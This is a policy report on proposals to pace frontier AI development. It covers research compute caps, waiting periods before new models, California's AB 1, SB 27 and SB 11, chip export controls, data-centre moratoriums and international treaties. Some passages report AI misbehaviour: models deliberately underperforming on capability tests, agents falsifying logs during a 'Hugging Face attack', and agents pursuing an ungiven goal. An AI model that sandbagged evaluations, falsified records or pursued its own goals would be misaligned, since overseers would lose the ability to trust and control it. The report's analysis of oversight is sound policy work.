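| 0.3 | 50% | 62% |

The exponent probably won't stay constant. AI researchers, unlike human ones, can't think without chips, so a cut in compute would slow research more as AI systems took over the work. Large training runs are also hard to do with less compute. With a tenth of the chips, a three-month run would take two and a half years, unless the company settled for a smaller model.

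### Keeping new models out of AI research

Another option is to let companies use only older models for AI research, for example those that finished training at least nine months ago. This rule restricts the help that researchers get from AI without restricting their use of chips.

The rule's effect depends on how fast models are improving. When the time horizon METR measures was doubling every seven months, a nine-month-old model had about 41 percent of the newest model's horizon. Now that it doubles every 3.6 months, the figure is 18 percent. The AI Futures Project pointed out that people who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research should mind this rule less, because if they are right, it changes little.

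The rule would also delay when a model capable of sabotaging research could start working on its own successor. The public would probably have new models before their developers could use them for research, the reverse of what usually happens now.

To enforce a limit on using AI models for AI research, auditors would have to examine what a model is doing and decide whether it counts. Speeding up a training program plainly counts and fixing the payroll system doesn't, but building a tool for testing models could go either way. Exceptions for safety research and monitoring would be sensible, though each would give companies another way to pass off restricted work as exempt.

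Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, suggested an even narrower version, in which the company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, but everyone else could use it that way. Howard, who opposes slowing AI research, argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. That doesn't follow, because a rival could use the best model to build a better one.

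In November, Amodei proposed a shorter delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which called for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

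| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The delays in the last column are longer than the wait because the company has to wait again with each new model. They are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from a group that expects AI to automate its own development soon. Under a forecast of slower progress, old models would be nearly as useful as new ones and the delays would be shorter.

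Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland put that delay at six weeks and estimated that it would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point he fears, so a 14-day wait for each would total 12 weeks.

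### Limits on measured capability and assessed risk

A government could also limit how capable a model may be or how fast capability may rise. The AI Futures Project mainly wanted capability measurements as a check on the compute shares, so that officials could tighten them if progress was still too fast. Government staff or outside evaluators would test unreleased models on a broad index, partly with private tests. A company might train a model to do badly on these tests. To catch this, evaluators could give the model extra training on the tested tasks, which tends to bring out hidden ability, and search the company's research records for evidence of this.

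Measurement error would be a problem even if companies were honest. Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed American models ranged from two to eight months, depending on the tests used. A speed limit based on such tests would lead to constant argument about whether anyone had broken it. A company may also not know how capable a model is until after training it.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, called "pacing" a vague term and proposed a conditional version. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If companies passed that level, the government would give them incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers, building new applications or making AI safer. The proposal aims to prevent an extreme acceleration, and IFP said that AI might still improve much faster under it than it does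 today.

The most ambitious rule would cap each company's risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover. Several independent assessors would estimate the chance that the company's work over the coming month leads to one, and the company would have to keep the weighted average of their estimates below a limit. As an example, the AI Futures Project supposed that racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of takeover, and that regulation could lower it to about 40 percent without letting China get ahead. Under those assumptions, the limit for each of three frontier companies would average roughly 1 percent a month.

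That is a very high risk to permit. The AI Futures Project itself contrasted it with American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. A monthly limit also doesn't cap the total risk. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk every month, their combined risk reaches 40 percent after about 17 months and 60 percent after 30. If the limit slows development without lowering the monthly risk, the total rises.

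In August the AI Futures Project thought a risk limit would be the best rule if the government carried it out well. Unlike a plain speed limit, it would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design, or for withdrawing a misbehaving model. But the risk estimates would depend on judgement, and companies would press the assessors to lower them. Assessors who look one month ahead may also give little credit for safety research whose benefits come years later.

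By December the group had changed its mind about what to do first, and Lifland wrote that it now preferred caps on research compute to rules that depend on proof of safety. Gan's model of a leader and a follower supports that choice. In the model, limiting the leader's research compute made catastrophe less likely, while a monthly risk ceiling and a ban on recent models made it more likely.

### Evaluators inside the companies

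All of these rules need someone who can see what a company is doing with its chips and unreleased models. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed this kind of access as the first of three steps. Each frontier company would give a team of embedded evaluators from an outside organisation, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

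His second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify their compliance. He didn't think the steps had to happen in strict order.

Amodei wanted to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown that a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are advanced enough for researchers to learn from their failures. He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. A common speed limit would also benefit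 his company if it were ahead when the limit began, which is a reason to judge the plan on its details.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Their access can make a big difference. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let them study only 18 days of activity. Evaluators embedded since the spring might have seen the warning signs in May. But evaluators do not slow development by themselves, and a company that invites them voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

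Amodei's November essay called for a law that would make embedded evaluators compulsory and require risk assessments before both training and internal use, along with outside tests of each frontier model. Lifland quotes the essay as saying that the government should be able to block a release, training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk, under a well-defined procedure.

### California's AB 1 and SB 27

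Two California bills would write several of these ideas into law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 and Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on 7 December 2026. Rob Bonta, the attorney general who is suing OpenAI, formally backs both bills.

AB 1 would strengthen SB 53. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarized it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. The bill would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, which would cover many more models, and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. According to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026), independent auditors would be stationed inside the companies. AB 1 also has a section on emergency shutdown, an idea California's legislators had dropped after the veto of SB 1047.

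SB 27 goes further and would limit research directly by capping the share of compute that a company may spend on frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. It would also impose a waiting period, counted from the last change to a model's weights. During this period, the company could train the model further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but couldn't use it to automate frontier research.

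The bill's limits would apply only to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes them as the five fastest-moving AI companies and says the state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every quarter.

| Date | What SB 27 would start |
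|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | Cap on research compute, and waiting period for new models |
| July 2027 | State power to limit the rate of progress in other ways and to set a minimum share of compute for safety |
| 1 October 2028 | Independent verification of companies' reports on their compute |

Becker's bill doesn't yet specify its two most important numbers, the share of compute a company may spend on research and the length of the waiting period, so nobody can calculate how much it would slow development. Lifland and colleagues thought that, "quite optimistically", it might gain a year or so.

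A court could order a company to comply and fine it, for each violation and each day, up to $1 million or a percentage of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. That percentage is also still blank. Without it the fines would be affordable, since $1 million a day for three months is about 1 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing from July to September 2026. Only the attorney general could bring a case, and there are no criminal penalties.

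Lifland and colleagues support the bill but found several ways around it:

- The cap and the waiting period ignore models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so a company could do its research with smaller ones. A new small model may already be better than the older large ones that the waiting period allows.
- Spending counts towards the $1 billion only if it goes on models above 10^25 FLOP.
- A start-up could use a frontier company's newest model for AI research without any wait, and the results might find their way back to that company.
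- Each developer chooses how to measure its own compute, and can pick the method that makes its research share look smallest.

The state would also have to take the companies' figures largely on trust at first. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes monthly reports on how each company divides its compute between research, customers and reducing risk. But independent verification starts 18 months after the cap, and the regulator cannot audit the companies itself in the meantime. AB 1's embedded evaluators could fill part of this gap if both bills passed.

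A start on 1 April would come less than four months after the first text, faster than any state law on frontier AI. California statutes ordinarily take effect the following January, so a 1 April start would require a two-thirds vote in each house. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the session begins in earnest on 4 January. Newsom leaves office that month, so his successor would decide whether to sign.

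Even a rule that takes effect in April 2027 may come late. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by May 2027, and his colleagues' median dates are later that year. If full automation would otherwise happen at the end of May, a rule that halved the speed of research from 1 April would delay it by only two months.

Some employees of the affected companies welcomed the bills. Mowshowitz reported support from two OpenAI employees, and a Google DeepMind researcher hoped Google would back the bills. Another commentator liked AB 1 but worried about SB 27's use of compute shares. These were personal views, like the signatures on the July letter.

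### Whether the US government could act at once

The AI Futures Project claimed that the US government could already make companies slow down "with essentially no further preparation". A reply on its site objected that "no law" lets anyone do this. An agency would need an existing statute to act under, or Congress would have to pass a new one, which the writer thought would take too long for the timelines in question.

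The claim is plausible in practice. An order to stop training large models would be short and would go to a handful of companies, and hundreds of employees at each would know if their company disobeyed. In June, Anthropic switched off two models within hours of receiving a letter from the Commerce Department.

The June letter relied on export powers that no court has tested for this use, and it didn't forbid Anthropic to train models. Its legal basis was strongest for the part about foreign employees who handle model weights. A government that wanted to act quickly could perhaps slow research by restricting those employees, but the effect on each company would depend on how many foreigners it employed, not on how dangerous its work was.

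The AI Futures Project also mentioned the Defense Production Act as a possible way to control chips. The Act lets a president direct the supply of goods for national defence. Using it to stop private research would be new, and companies could challenge that use in court. The group acknowledged that some of its proposals, and an agency with the power to compel audits, might need approval from Congress.

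So the reply is more accurate about lasting limits on training. An order without clear authority might still hold for some weeks, because companies may prefer to obey while they negotiate, as Anthropic did. Companies could also agree to slow down, but Amodei warned that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support, probably because competition law restricts deals between rivals to produce less.

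### China, mistaken limits and abuse of power

The most common objection to slowing American companies is that Chinese ones would overtake them. The AI Futures Project put the American lead at four to eight months, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. The United States could use that year to improve safety and security, and speed up again if China got too close. China might also choose to slow down.

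This answer is convincing for a short delay, because a waiting period that sets American companies back two to five months is within most estimates of their lead. It is much less convincing for a delay of a year or more, since there is little evidence on how much Chinese developers depend on American ones. The plan to speed up again is also risky because the race would resume when models are more capable and mistakes do more harm. Lifland himself thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, so he sees a domestic slowdown mainly as a way to gain time for an international agreement.

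Another objection is that officials will set the limits badly. Dean Ball, who helped make the case for entity-based rules, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that he opposed safety standards for frontier models at the time because he doubted that policymakers could design them well. In March 2026, Leicht called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" in *Threading the Needle*. A limit that is too strict or comes too early delays new medicines and other benefits while models are still fairly harmless. IFP wrote that governments shouldn't lightly decide to slow frontier AI.

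Advocates of pacing mostly respond to objections by proposing trial runs. The AI Futures Project would begin with a safety share of 5 to 20 percent and learn from the mistakes. Its members disagreed about whether strict limits would be a good idea today, but agreed that limits should be strict once AI can do nearly all of a company's software engineering. IFP preferred preparation with little downside. None of its 23 recommendations would itself cap research, and they include at least $84 million a year for CAISI and a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify.

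In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz observed of the wider debate that how much people worry about mistaken limits depends largely on how fast they expect AI to improve. He wouldn't have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier, for fear that officials would carry it out badly, but he now thinks doing nothing is riskier. That fear is reasonable for SB 27 in particular, since the bill would have an emergency-management office reset research limits every quarter.

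Companies will try to game any limit. The AI Futures Project relied on auditors, whistleblowers and heavy penalties to prevent this. It also suggested using AI systems as auditors, because an AI can inspect a company's secrets and then have its memory erased. But some of OpenAI's agents falsified their logs during the Hugging Face attack, so somebody would have to check the AI auditors too. Compute shares are probably the hardest of these limits to fake on a large scale, since thousands of chips are hard to hide and leave records.

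Officials might also misuse the power to slow a company down. Some observers suspected that the Commerce Department had singled out Anthropic in its treatment of the company in June. The AI Futures Project argued that compute shares are harder to misuse this way, because the same percentages apply to everyone and a breach is fairly easy to prove. A risk score depends on an assessor's opinion, so a government could use it to punish a company it disliked without leaving much evidence.

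The same percentage would burden some companies more than others, though. A company with hundreds of millions of users can devote 70 percent of its chips to customers without much trouble. A company that only does research and has no product yet would have to find customers or leave most of its chips idle. Legislators could allow for such cases, but each exception would give officials some of the discretion that fixed percentages are meant to remove.

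## Moratoriums, chip controls and other wide-ranging measures

Limiting only a few American companies leaves all other developers free to continue, so some governments and campaigners prefer measures that cover those developers too. These measures vary widely in speed. The US government's newest rule on AI chips took effect three days after officials published its text, while the most ambitious international agreements might take decades to build.

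### What chip controls have done to Chinese developers

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Sellers need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and for most of that time BIS's default was to refuse. AI developers, hospitals and online shops all use these chips, so the controls are a broad measure, but only in the countries they target. The controls do not limit how many chips American developers can buy.

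Chinese developers have said that the controls hurt them. In July 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to a smaller amount of training compute. A month later Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. Companies have an obvious reason to complain about a rule that limits their purchases, but DeepSeek's statement about V3.2 is more convincing than most because the company was admitting a weakness in its own product.

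The size of the effect is much less clear. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, have stayed an average of three or four months behind leading closed models through more than three years of chip controls. It is hard to know whether the controls achieved little or kept Chinese companies from catching up completely, because nobody can observe what would have happened if China had had free access to chips.

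Even very effective controls on China wouldn't delay the first appearance of a hazardous capability if an American company was going to develop it first. But they can make a narrow domestic rule more effective. For example, if a Chinese follower is four months behind the American leaders and learns nothing from them, a rule that delays the leaders by twelve months delays the capability by only four. Chip controls that extend the follower's lag to eight months would double that delay to eight months.

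The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. Huawei already does, and Chinese officials have discouraged companies from buying some of the American chips that Washington still allows them to buy. If China becomes self-sufficient, the United States will lose this way of slowing Chinese developers, and any later treaty based on tracking chips will have to cover more factories.

### Smuggled, bought and rented chips

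Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Smuggled chips are seldom all in one place, but if they were, 140,000 would be more than enough for several frontier training runs.

Chinese companies could also get chips without bringing them into China. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide licence requirements the Biden administration had issued in January. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies with subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may then have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips there without a licence. BIS (2026) stated in guidance published on 31 May 2026 that companies with a Chinese parent needed a licence wherever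 they were, under a requirement older than the Diffusion Rule. Some sellers may therefore have spent a year misunderstanding or ignoring a rule that was still in force.

Renting Nvidia chips was simpler because it was legal. A Chinese developer could use them over the internet while they stayed in someone else's data centre abroad. Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to this gap in July 2026, and by early August, nearly four years after the controls began, BIS was mapping how Chinese companies rented chips overseas (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

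The government also loosened the chip controls itself. From 15 January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to consider each application individually. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the conditions, which include enough supply for American buyers, third-party testing in the United States, and safeguards on remote access. Chip controls are therefore easy to change in both directions, because an agency can tighten them without a vote in Congress and the government can loosen them again in the next trade negotiation.

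The Diffusion Rule would have covered nearly every country, and American companies and allied governments protested against it. BIS abandoned it four months after issuing it and formally repealed most of it in November 2026.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how BIS tried to close the rental gap in its chip controls. The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. It doesn't ban renting computing power to Chinese companies. Because the rule regulates hardware, BIS didn't have to argue that using a computer over the internet is an export, which was the weak point of its June order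 against Anthropic.

BIS set the threshold for significant compute at a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure is roughly the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. If each chip achieves 40 percent of 10^15 operations a second, 760 chips would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26.

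The rule's limit is low enough to stop a frontier training run in any one data centre. The rule also adds together data centres networked to work as a unit. A Chinese developer could still rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected companies. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could run small experiments or generate training data.

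BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Even SB 53, the quickest of the three state laws on frontier AI, took nearly six months from its first text to become binding. BIS was faster because it used powers it already had, as the Commerce Department did in June, and invited public comments only after the rule was in force. Acting this quickly carries legal risk, and Morrison Foerster called some of the rule's assertions about earlier data-centre deals contestable.

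Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas computing power. As a rough calculation, suppose each release brings Moonshot to within three months of the frontier, and the gap then grows by a month every month until the next release. Moonshot would be six months behind on average with releases six months apart, and nine months behind with releases a year apart. The true effect could be larger, because a company with fewer chips may also release weaker models, or smaller, if Moonshot finds other chips. Moonshot also has an interest in persuading people that the rule is too harsh, so its forecast may be too pessimistic. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

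Much of the burden falls on organisations that have nothing to do with frontier AI. The rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the sale, but a Brazilian university or a Thai bank is not.

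### Pausing the construction of data centres

A moratorium on data centres would restrict the leading AI developers as well as those behind them. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a national halt, but it has not become law and would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Legislators in several states, including New York and Georgia, proposed statewide pauses in early 2026. Local governments have moved faster. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban in August 2025, and several counties in Georgia have paused applications.

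Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition to data centers, found that opponents blocked $18 billion worth of American projects and delayed another $46 billion worth between May 2024 and March 2025. A project that one county refuses may go ahead in the next, so the combined total is a poor measure of how much computing power the country lost.

Data-centre moratoriums attract supporters who have no particular view on hazardous AI. People who live near a proposed data centre usually object to its noise, its water use or its effect on electricity bills. Their objections give a moratorium wider support than a rule on training runs, but a quieter building with its own power supply might satisfy many of them without slowing AI.

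A ban on building data centres takes a long time to affect computing power. Large data centres commonly take one to three years to build, and a ban that covers only new projects lets companies finish those already under way. If a ban begins in six months and construction takes 18 months, the first data centre it prevents would have opened two years from now. The ban would therefore not delay a hazardous capability that is 18 months away.

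In Ireland, for example, the grid operator EirGrid largely stopped agreeing to connect new data centres around Dublin in 2021. Data centres' share of the country's metered electricity use still rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, because companies with existing contracts kept expanding.

Companies can also put better chips into existing data centres. Epoch AI has estimated that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40 percent a year. If a company replaced every chip after two years, the same electricity supply would support nearly twice as much computing. Companies can convert other buildings too, as xAI did when it installed its first large cluster in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days, so a ban on building data centres would need to cover conversions.

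When data-centre space does run short, other users may suffer before AI companies do. Most data centres store files, process payments and run websites as well as, or instead of, training AI. A frontier developer with billions of dollars can outbid a hospital or a small software company for the remaining capacity. A moratorium could therefore raise prices for everybody while barely slowing frontier research.

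Construction can also move abroad. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed, with strict conditions, in 2022. Developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, which became one of the busiest data-centre markets in Asia. BIS has singled out Malaysia, among other countries, for the risk that chips there will reach China. An American moratorium could similarly send projects to the Gulf states or elsewhere in Asia, where American officials would have more trouble inspecting them. Chip export controls could limit this, so a moratorium would work better with them than alone.

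### Bans on self-improving AI and superintelligence

A legislature could ban the most dangerous research instead of restricting chips or buildings. Mowshowitz calls SB 11, one of the California bills of 7 December 2026, "an outright moratorium", but it is probably narrower than that. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes what appears to be the same bill, by Senator Jerry McNerney, as a temporary pause on developing recursive self-improvement. Under such a pause, companies could still sell chatbots, build data centres and train new models, as long as AI systems didn't do much of the research.

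In practice, a ban on automating AI research would apply to mostly the same companies as SB 27, the bill that would cap their research compute, because few others can automate frontier research today. One gap in SB 27 is that it exempts companies that spend less than $1 billion a year, so it would miss a start-up that obtained a leading company's best model and used it for AI research. A ban could apply to everyone, including that start-up.

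How many bystanders a ban on AI self-improvement affects would depend on how it defines self-improvement. Many programmers use AI to write code, and some of them work on AI products. If the ban covered any AI system that helps to improve another, a shop that used a chatbot to tune its product recommendations would break the law. A company could evade a ban that covered only research that runs without people by having one employee approve whatever the AI systems proposed.

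SB 11 might also come late, since it would not take effect until January 2028 without a two-thirds vote in each house. Congress could override it with a law such as the draft Great American AI Act, which Newsweek says could conflict with some of California's proposals.

Federal politicians have proposed broader bans. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to outlaw self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. His bill would carry criminal penalties, while SB 27 has only civil penalties. Sanders went further in September 2026 with a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry.

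A ban on superintelligence alone would leave much hazardous development legal. The models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were not superintelligent. A developer could also come very close to superintelligence before anyone agreed that it had arrived, so officials would need an earlier, measurable limit. Any federal bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January has to be reintroduced.

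### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

All of these bans would apply only within national borders. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, has drafted an international treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of superintelligence until it can proceed safely, with no set date for resuming.

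The draft would forbid anyone in a member country to train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. That limit is a hundredth of the American states' threshold and less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train DeepSeek's V3, a 2024 model. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be legal under supervision. People could keep using existing AI systems.

To enforce the cap, member countries would track AI chips and register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. An unregistered cluster working alone would need about five years or more to reach 10^24 FLOP at the speed assumed above. Inspectors would check how the registered clusters were being used.

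Chip monitoring wouldn't be enough for long. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling 2.8-fold a year, the rough rate that Epoch AI's data suggest, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about four and a half years. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. This is the draft's most intrusive part, because to enforce it governments have to watch what scientists study and publish as well as count chips.

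The draft's defenders accept that it would mean giving up beneficial AI and the American lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and creating some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also accept that inspections might leak secrets, but they think racing to superintelligence is worse. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to sign.

### Plan A and a slower route to 2040

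The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a less drastic agreement. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan aims to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, the United States and China make a verified deal that bans runaway self-improvement, then spend more than a decade making AI safe and spreading power over it widely.

*Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's linchpin. In the scenario, the American government sees a series of alarming models but feels unable to act alone because its analysts keep warning that China would carry on. The agreement removes that obstacle. Its main restrictions would apply to a narrow target, frontier research in both countries, but the plan needs very broad cooperation and inspection.

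In the Plan A scenario, economic output still roughly doubles every year during the slowdown, and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" but want to avoid the risks that come with growth. People who favour faster AI development rejected the plan anyway, because they don't accept that superintelligence would be so dangerous.

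Two other commenters think Plan A is too weak, though neither offered a calculation. One objected that it does little to stop researchers from publishing discoveries that bring superintelligence closer, and compared this with the much stricter limits on what nuclear weapons experts may disclose. The other suggested heavy restrictions on the supply of chips, and guessed that these alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances.

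The two plans also differ from the American bills in how soon they could start. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) wrote that building international institutions for frontier AI "may take years or decades" and suggested doing it in steps. Countries would first require risk assessments for large training runs at home. An international agency would then check their regulatory systems, and countries without an approved system would lose access to advanced chips. The chip controls would be broad, but few companies would have to submit to inspection.

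People who want a treaty can also support a narrow law. Lifland and colleagues hope SB 27 will gain time to reach Plan A or MIRI's treaty. A year's delay would help only if negotiators used it, because a California statute cannot make two governments sign an agreement.

### China's part in any agreement

American chip controls complicate the request for Chinese cooperation. The US government has spent four years keeping chips from Chinese companies, and some American executives now want everyone to slow down. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a shared limit on the pace of AI development would preserve the American lead, particularly if the chip controls stayed in place.

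China has supported some international cooperation on AI. In November 2024 President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with an emphasis on sharing the technology with poorer countries. Both came well before the American calls for pacing in 2026, and neither limits how fast anyone develops AI. They suggest that China will discuss AI risks, but they are poor evidence that it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

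Relaxing the chip controls could be part of a bargain in which China accepts inspections in return for chips. Belfield's proposal likewise offers access to chips as the reward for joining. But the offer loses value as China learns to make good chips itself.

### Followers, small developers and hidden projects

If everyone obeyed a broad measure, no outsider could catch up while the leaders waited, and the uncertainty about how much followers copy from leaders would no longer matter.

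Broad measures also become more useful as training gets cheaper. A rule for companies that spend $1 billion a year can miss a small developer that later reaches the same capability for $20 million, while a limit on chips applies to both. But a small developer needs fewer chips each year to reach that capability, so officials would have to keep lowering the limit and monitor more organisations each time.

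Hidden projects are the hardest case for a narrow rule. A military laboratory or a company with secret backers won't report its spending to a state office. It will still need chips, and Belfield pointed out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use items that nuclear suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors who tracked every advanced chip from the factory could notice when a few thousand went missing. They would have more trouble with the millions of chips that companies had bought before tracking began.

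### Verification and surveillance

The breadth that lets a rule find hidden projects also makes it intrusive. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars, which a university department or a medium-sized business can afford, and MIRI's treaty would put every cluster of that size on a register. A government needs a team of specialists to watch ten frontier companies, but watching everyone with that many chips takes a large inspectorate in every member country.

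Some technical methods would reduce the intrusion. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with a secret training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is calculating. But a chip running a hospital's software would look just as suspicious, so someone would still have to investigate.

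A government could also use a chip register to find out, for example, which newspapers or opposition groups had bought their own computers to avoid official monitoring. The danger is greatest in countries where courts can't restrain officials. MIRI's draft accepts some of this risk on the ground that an AI race creates more. That judgement depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, because the case for permanent supervision of computing is weak if the chance is 1 percent but very strong if it is 50 percent.

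### What happens when a halt ends

A temporary halt can lose part of its effect afterwards. Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years, but factories continue to make chips and researchers continue to improve their methods. Epoch AI found that the world's stock of AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year. With that growth and the 2.8-fold yearly gain in efficiency, the increase in effective compute during the halt is:

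increase = (2.6 × 2.8)^2 ≈ 53

| What continues during a two-year halt | Increase in effective compute by the end |
|---|---|
| Chip production and better methods | 53-fold |
| Better methods only | 7.8-fold |
| Chip production only | 6.8-fold |
| Neither | None |

Without the halt, the same 53-fold increase would have been spread over two years, with several generations of models to test along the way. After the halt, developers could use all of it in their next training run. That would undo part of the delay, and the jump in capability could be much larger than any safety researchers had dealt with.

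These figures probably exaggerate the jump. Researchers learn a lot about efficient training by training large models, so a halt would slow their progress, and companies would order fewer chips if they couldn't use them. A halt would also give safety researchers two more years with today's models. Still, the calculation is a reason to prefer limits on chip production over limits on training alone, because fewer chips would pile up. It is also a reason to lift any limit gradually.

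The collapse of a global pause would be more dangerous than a planned ending, because nobody would lift the limits in stages. The first country to leave a treaty would have the most to gain from moving quickly, and the others would have to assume that it had started work before announcing its exit. Critics of MIRI's proposed treaty think that a pause would eventually break down and leave the world where it started. Supporters can answer that the world would have had more time to prepare, but this is true only if governments had funded safety research during the pause.

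## Targeted and general regulation in other industries

Governments have used narrow rules to limit pollution (the US Acid Rain Program), bank risk (the size thresholds in American bank supervision) and dangerous virus experiments (a pause in US federal funding for some virus research). The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits the use of personal data, is broad. Researchers or officials have measured at least some of the effects of each.

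### The Acid Rain Program

Coal-burning power stations release sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain and forms particles that damage lungs. In 1990 Congress set out to cut annual emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. Each generating unit in the resulting program needed one allowance for every ton it emitted, and its owner could buy, sell or save allowances.

To reduce acid rain, Congress regulated the worst polluters first. According to EPA's *Acid Rain Program*, the first phase began in 1995 and covered 263 units at 110 mostly coal-burning plants in 21 states. Their owners added another 182 units under special provisions. The second phase began in 2000 and raised the total to more than 2,000 units.

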